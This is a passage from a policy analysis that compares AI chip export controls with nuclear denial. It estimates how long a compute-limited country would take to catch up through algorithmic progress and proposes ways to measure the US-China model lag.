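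A newer estimate shows a faster fall but is less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed ability falls by a factor of about six each year, with a range from 1 (no fall) to 50. The range is wide because the estimate depends on how much extra computing power improves ability, which they could measure in only three families of models.

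Suppose that a country has a tenth of the computing power that the leader used to reach some capability. Its computing power never grows, but it learns of every improvement in algorithms as soon as the leader does. It can train an equally good model once the requirement has fallen tenfold:

delay in years = log(10) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the delay is 2.1 years, and if they improve sixfold, it is 1.3 years. At fiftyfold it would be about seven months, and with no improvement the delay would never end. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the two central estimates.

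| What changes | Delay at 3 times a year | Delay at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| The country's computing power doubles every nine months | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Improvements in algorithms help it only half as fast | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
| It pools all its chips, while the leader splits its own equally among five laboratories | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
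| It wants the capability that the leader reaches a year later, with five times the computing power | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| It obtains a copy of the finished model | None | None |

The second row uses Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the world's AI computing power is growing. The third allows for the possibility that some improvements help only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the growth of computing power, rather than the passage of time, may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms. If so, a country whose computing power stayed flat would miss much of that progress, and the catch-up time in the first row is too short.

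The fifth row shows that a moving frontier favours denial. A state keeps the uranium it has enriched even if suppliers later refuse to sell to it, but the AI frontier keeps advancing. The computing power behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a country with a fixed stock of chips takes longer to reach each new capability. In Ho and colleagues' 2025 study, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have contributed about 0.3. A country with no new chips would thus improve at a little over half the frontier's pace.

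Better hardware could also shorten these delays. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. If a country with a fixed budget could buy the newest chips, which export controls are meant to prevent, it would gain this on top of the improvement in algorithms, cutting the 2.1-year delay to 1.7 years.

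As with the lag between models, export controls would account for only part of these delays. Suppose the country would have had a fifth of the leader's computing power without controls, instead of a tenth. Under the first row's assumptions, the controls then account for log(2) ÷ log(3) years, or about eight months, of the 2.1-year delay. If algorithms improve sixfold each year, the controls account for about five months of the 1.3-year delay.

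### A target that can retaliate

Most targets of nuclear denial were poor or had little industry. Libya could not assemble the centrifuges it bought. China had fewer industrial resources in 1960 than it has now, yet it made weapons-grade uranium within four years of losing its Soviet supplier. A large industrial power can more easily replace what suppliers withhold, so this difference also weakens the case for chip controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI. The Cipher Brief argues that the controls have delayed China while also creating a separate Chinese industry, but it doesn't estimate how long the delay was.

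China can also retaliate against countries that deny it technology. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, writes that Beijing's export controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need, "spooked" the Trump administration into a less aggressive technology policy. China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Pakistan had comparable leverage over Washington only during the Afghan war.

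Beijing has itself refused chips, first the H20 and then the H200. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents that the H200 could not enter the country, although Washington had licensed some sales. Graylin and Rosenwasser think Beijing wanted to force companies to buy Chinese chips. If they are right, China accepted slower progress on its AI models for a stronger chip industry.

The nuclear record applies better to chip controls aimed at small states or terrorist groups, the targets Hendrycks and colleagues intend. These buyers have little industry and nothing to threaten suppliers with. Open models are the main gap in such controls, because a buyer can download a model it could never have trained.

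### Which nuclear findings carry over

Countries could get around nuclear controls when a supplier was still willing to sell to them, whether a government such as France or a network such as Khan's. Chip controls have the same weakness because they depend on continued cooperation from governments such as the Netherlands and Japan, and on resellers and cloud companies that may profit from ignoring violations. Controls are easier to agree on because chipmaking is concentrated, but any government whose cooperation is essential can undo them by withdrawing it.

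Like nuclear programs, China can switch to another route when one is blocked, and switching may be easier with chips. In Brown and colleagues' model, interference did the most damage when it hit steps that every route shared, but China's routes have little in common. Smuggling and renting provide American chips, domestic factories provide Chinese ones, and better algorithms reduce the need for either. Restricting chipmaking machines and memory hurts the factories but not the other routes.

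Supporters and critics of the comparison agree that the value of a delay depends on what happens in the meantime. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing power may influence when a capability becomes widely available, not whether it does, so society needs to use the time to prepare. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls give a country time before its competitors catch up, and raises the question of how the country should use it.

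Delay, however, was more useful against nuclear programs, because some governments gave theirs up in the meantime, even without a settlement. China is very unlikely to give up AI, which its companies sell and its officials want used across the economy. Chip controls are therefore useful only if other countries use the extra time, for example to protect their computer networks or negotiate limits with Beijing.

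Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argues that strict controls make less sense if AI far beyond human ability is not close. That reasoning is sound, since a lead of several months matters most just before a decisive advance. But the article also claims that progress has plateaued, which the evidence doesn't support. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, although their method often detects such changes when none occurred.

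The nuclear estimates of delay in years do not apply to AI chips. They refer to a delay of zero to five years in getting a first bomb or enough material to make one, and AI has no equivalent endpoint. Miller's finding that the threat of sanctions discourages governments from starting a program is also little help with a country that already has a large AI industry. Illicit orders helped expose secret nuclear programs, but they don't provide the same warning about AI because China's AI development is already public knowledge.

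### What to measure

A researcher could use a common scale like the one Ho and colleagues built to record when American and Chinese models first reach each level of ability. On that scale, a gap of 0.2 units would equal a lag of about four months at the recent pace of frontier progress. The trend in the lag is more informative than its size on any one date. If China's computing power is falling further behind and nothing makes up for it, the lag should grow. A steady or shrinking lag would mean that chips are getting past the export controls, or that better algorithms and copied models are making up for the shortfall.

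To tell these explanations apart, the researcher would need to know how much computing power was used to build each model. If Chinese laboratories used about as much as American ones did for the same result, chips are reaching them. If they used far less, they are relying on better methods or learning from other companies' models. Laboratories often keep these figures secret, so governments may have to estimate them from the size and power use of data centres.

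Comparing China's lag across different AI abilities would help separate the effect of the controls from other causes, such as smaller budgets. A shortage of chips should lengthen the lag mainly in abilities that need huge training runs, and less in those that need mostly good data or clever design. If China is equally far behind in both, something other than chips is probably responsible.

Measuring only how far Chinese models lag behind American ones would miss the effect of chip controls on AI use in China. Researchers should also track how many requests Chinese companies can serve, what they charge and how often they turn customers away. A country might match the best American model within months and still be unable to run its own model for most of its businesses.

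Researchers could estimate how many chips China would have bought without the controls by comparing Chinese AI companies with those in countries free to buy chips, measuring how much computing power each has per dollar invested. If Chinese companies have half as much per dollar, the log(2) calculation gives a rough estimate of the delay in months.

Governments should also record what they did with those months. For example, they could list the software weaknesses that the best closed models can find, then check how many of them their agencies and companies have fixed by the time an open model can find them too. If most are still unfixed, the controls may have delayed China without making anyone safer.
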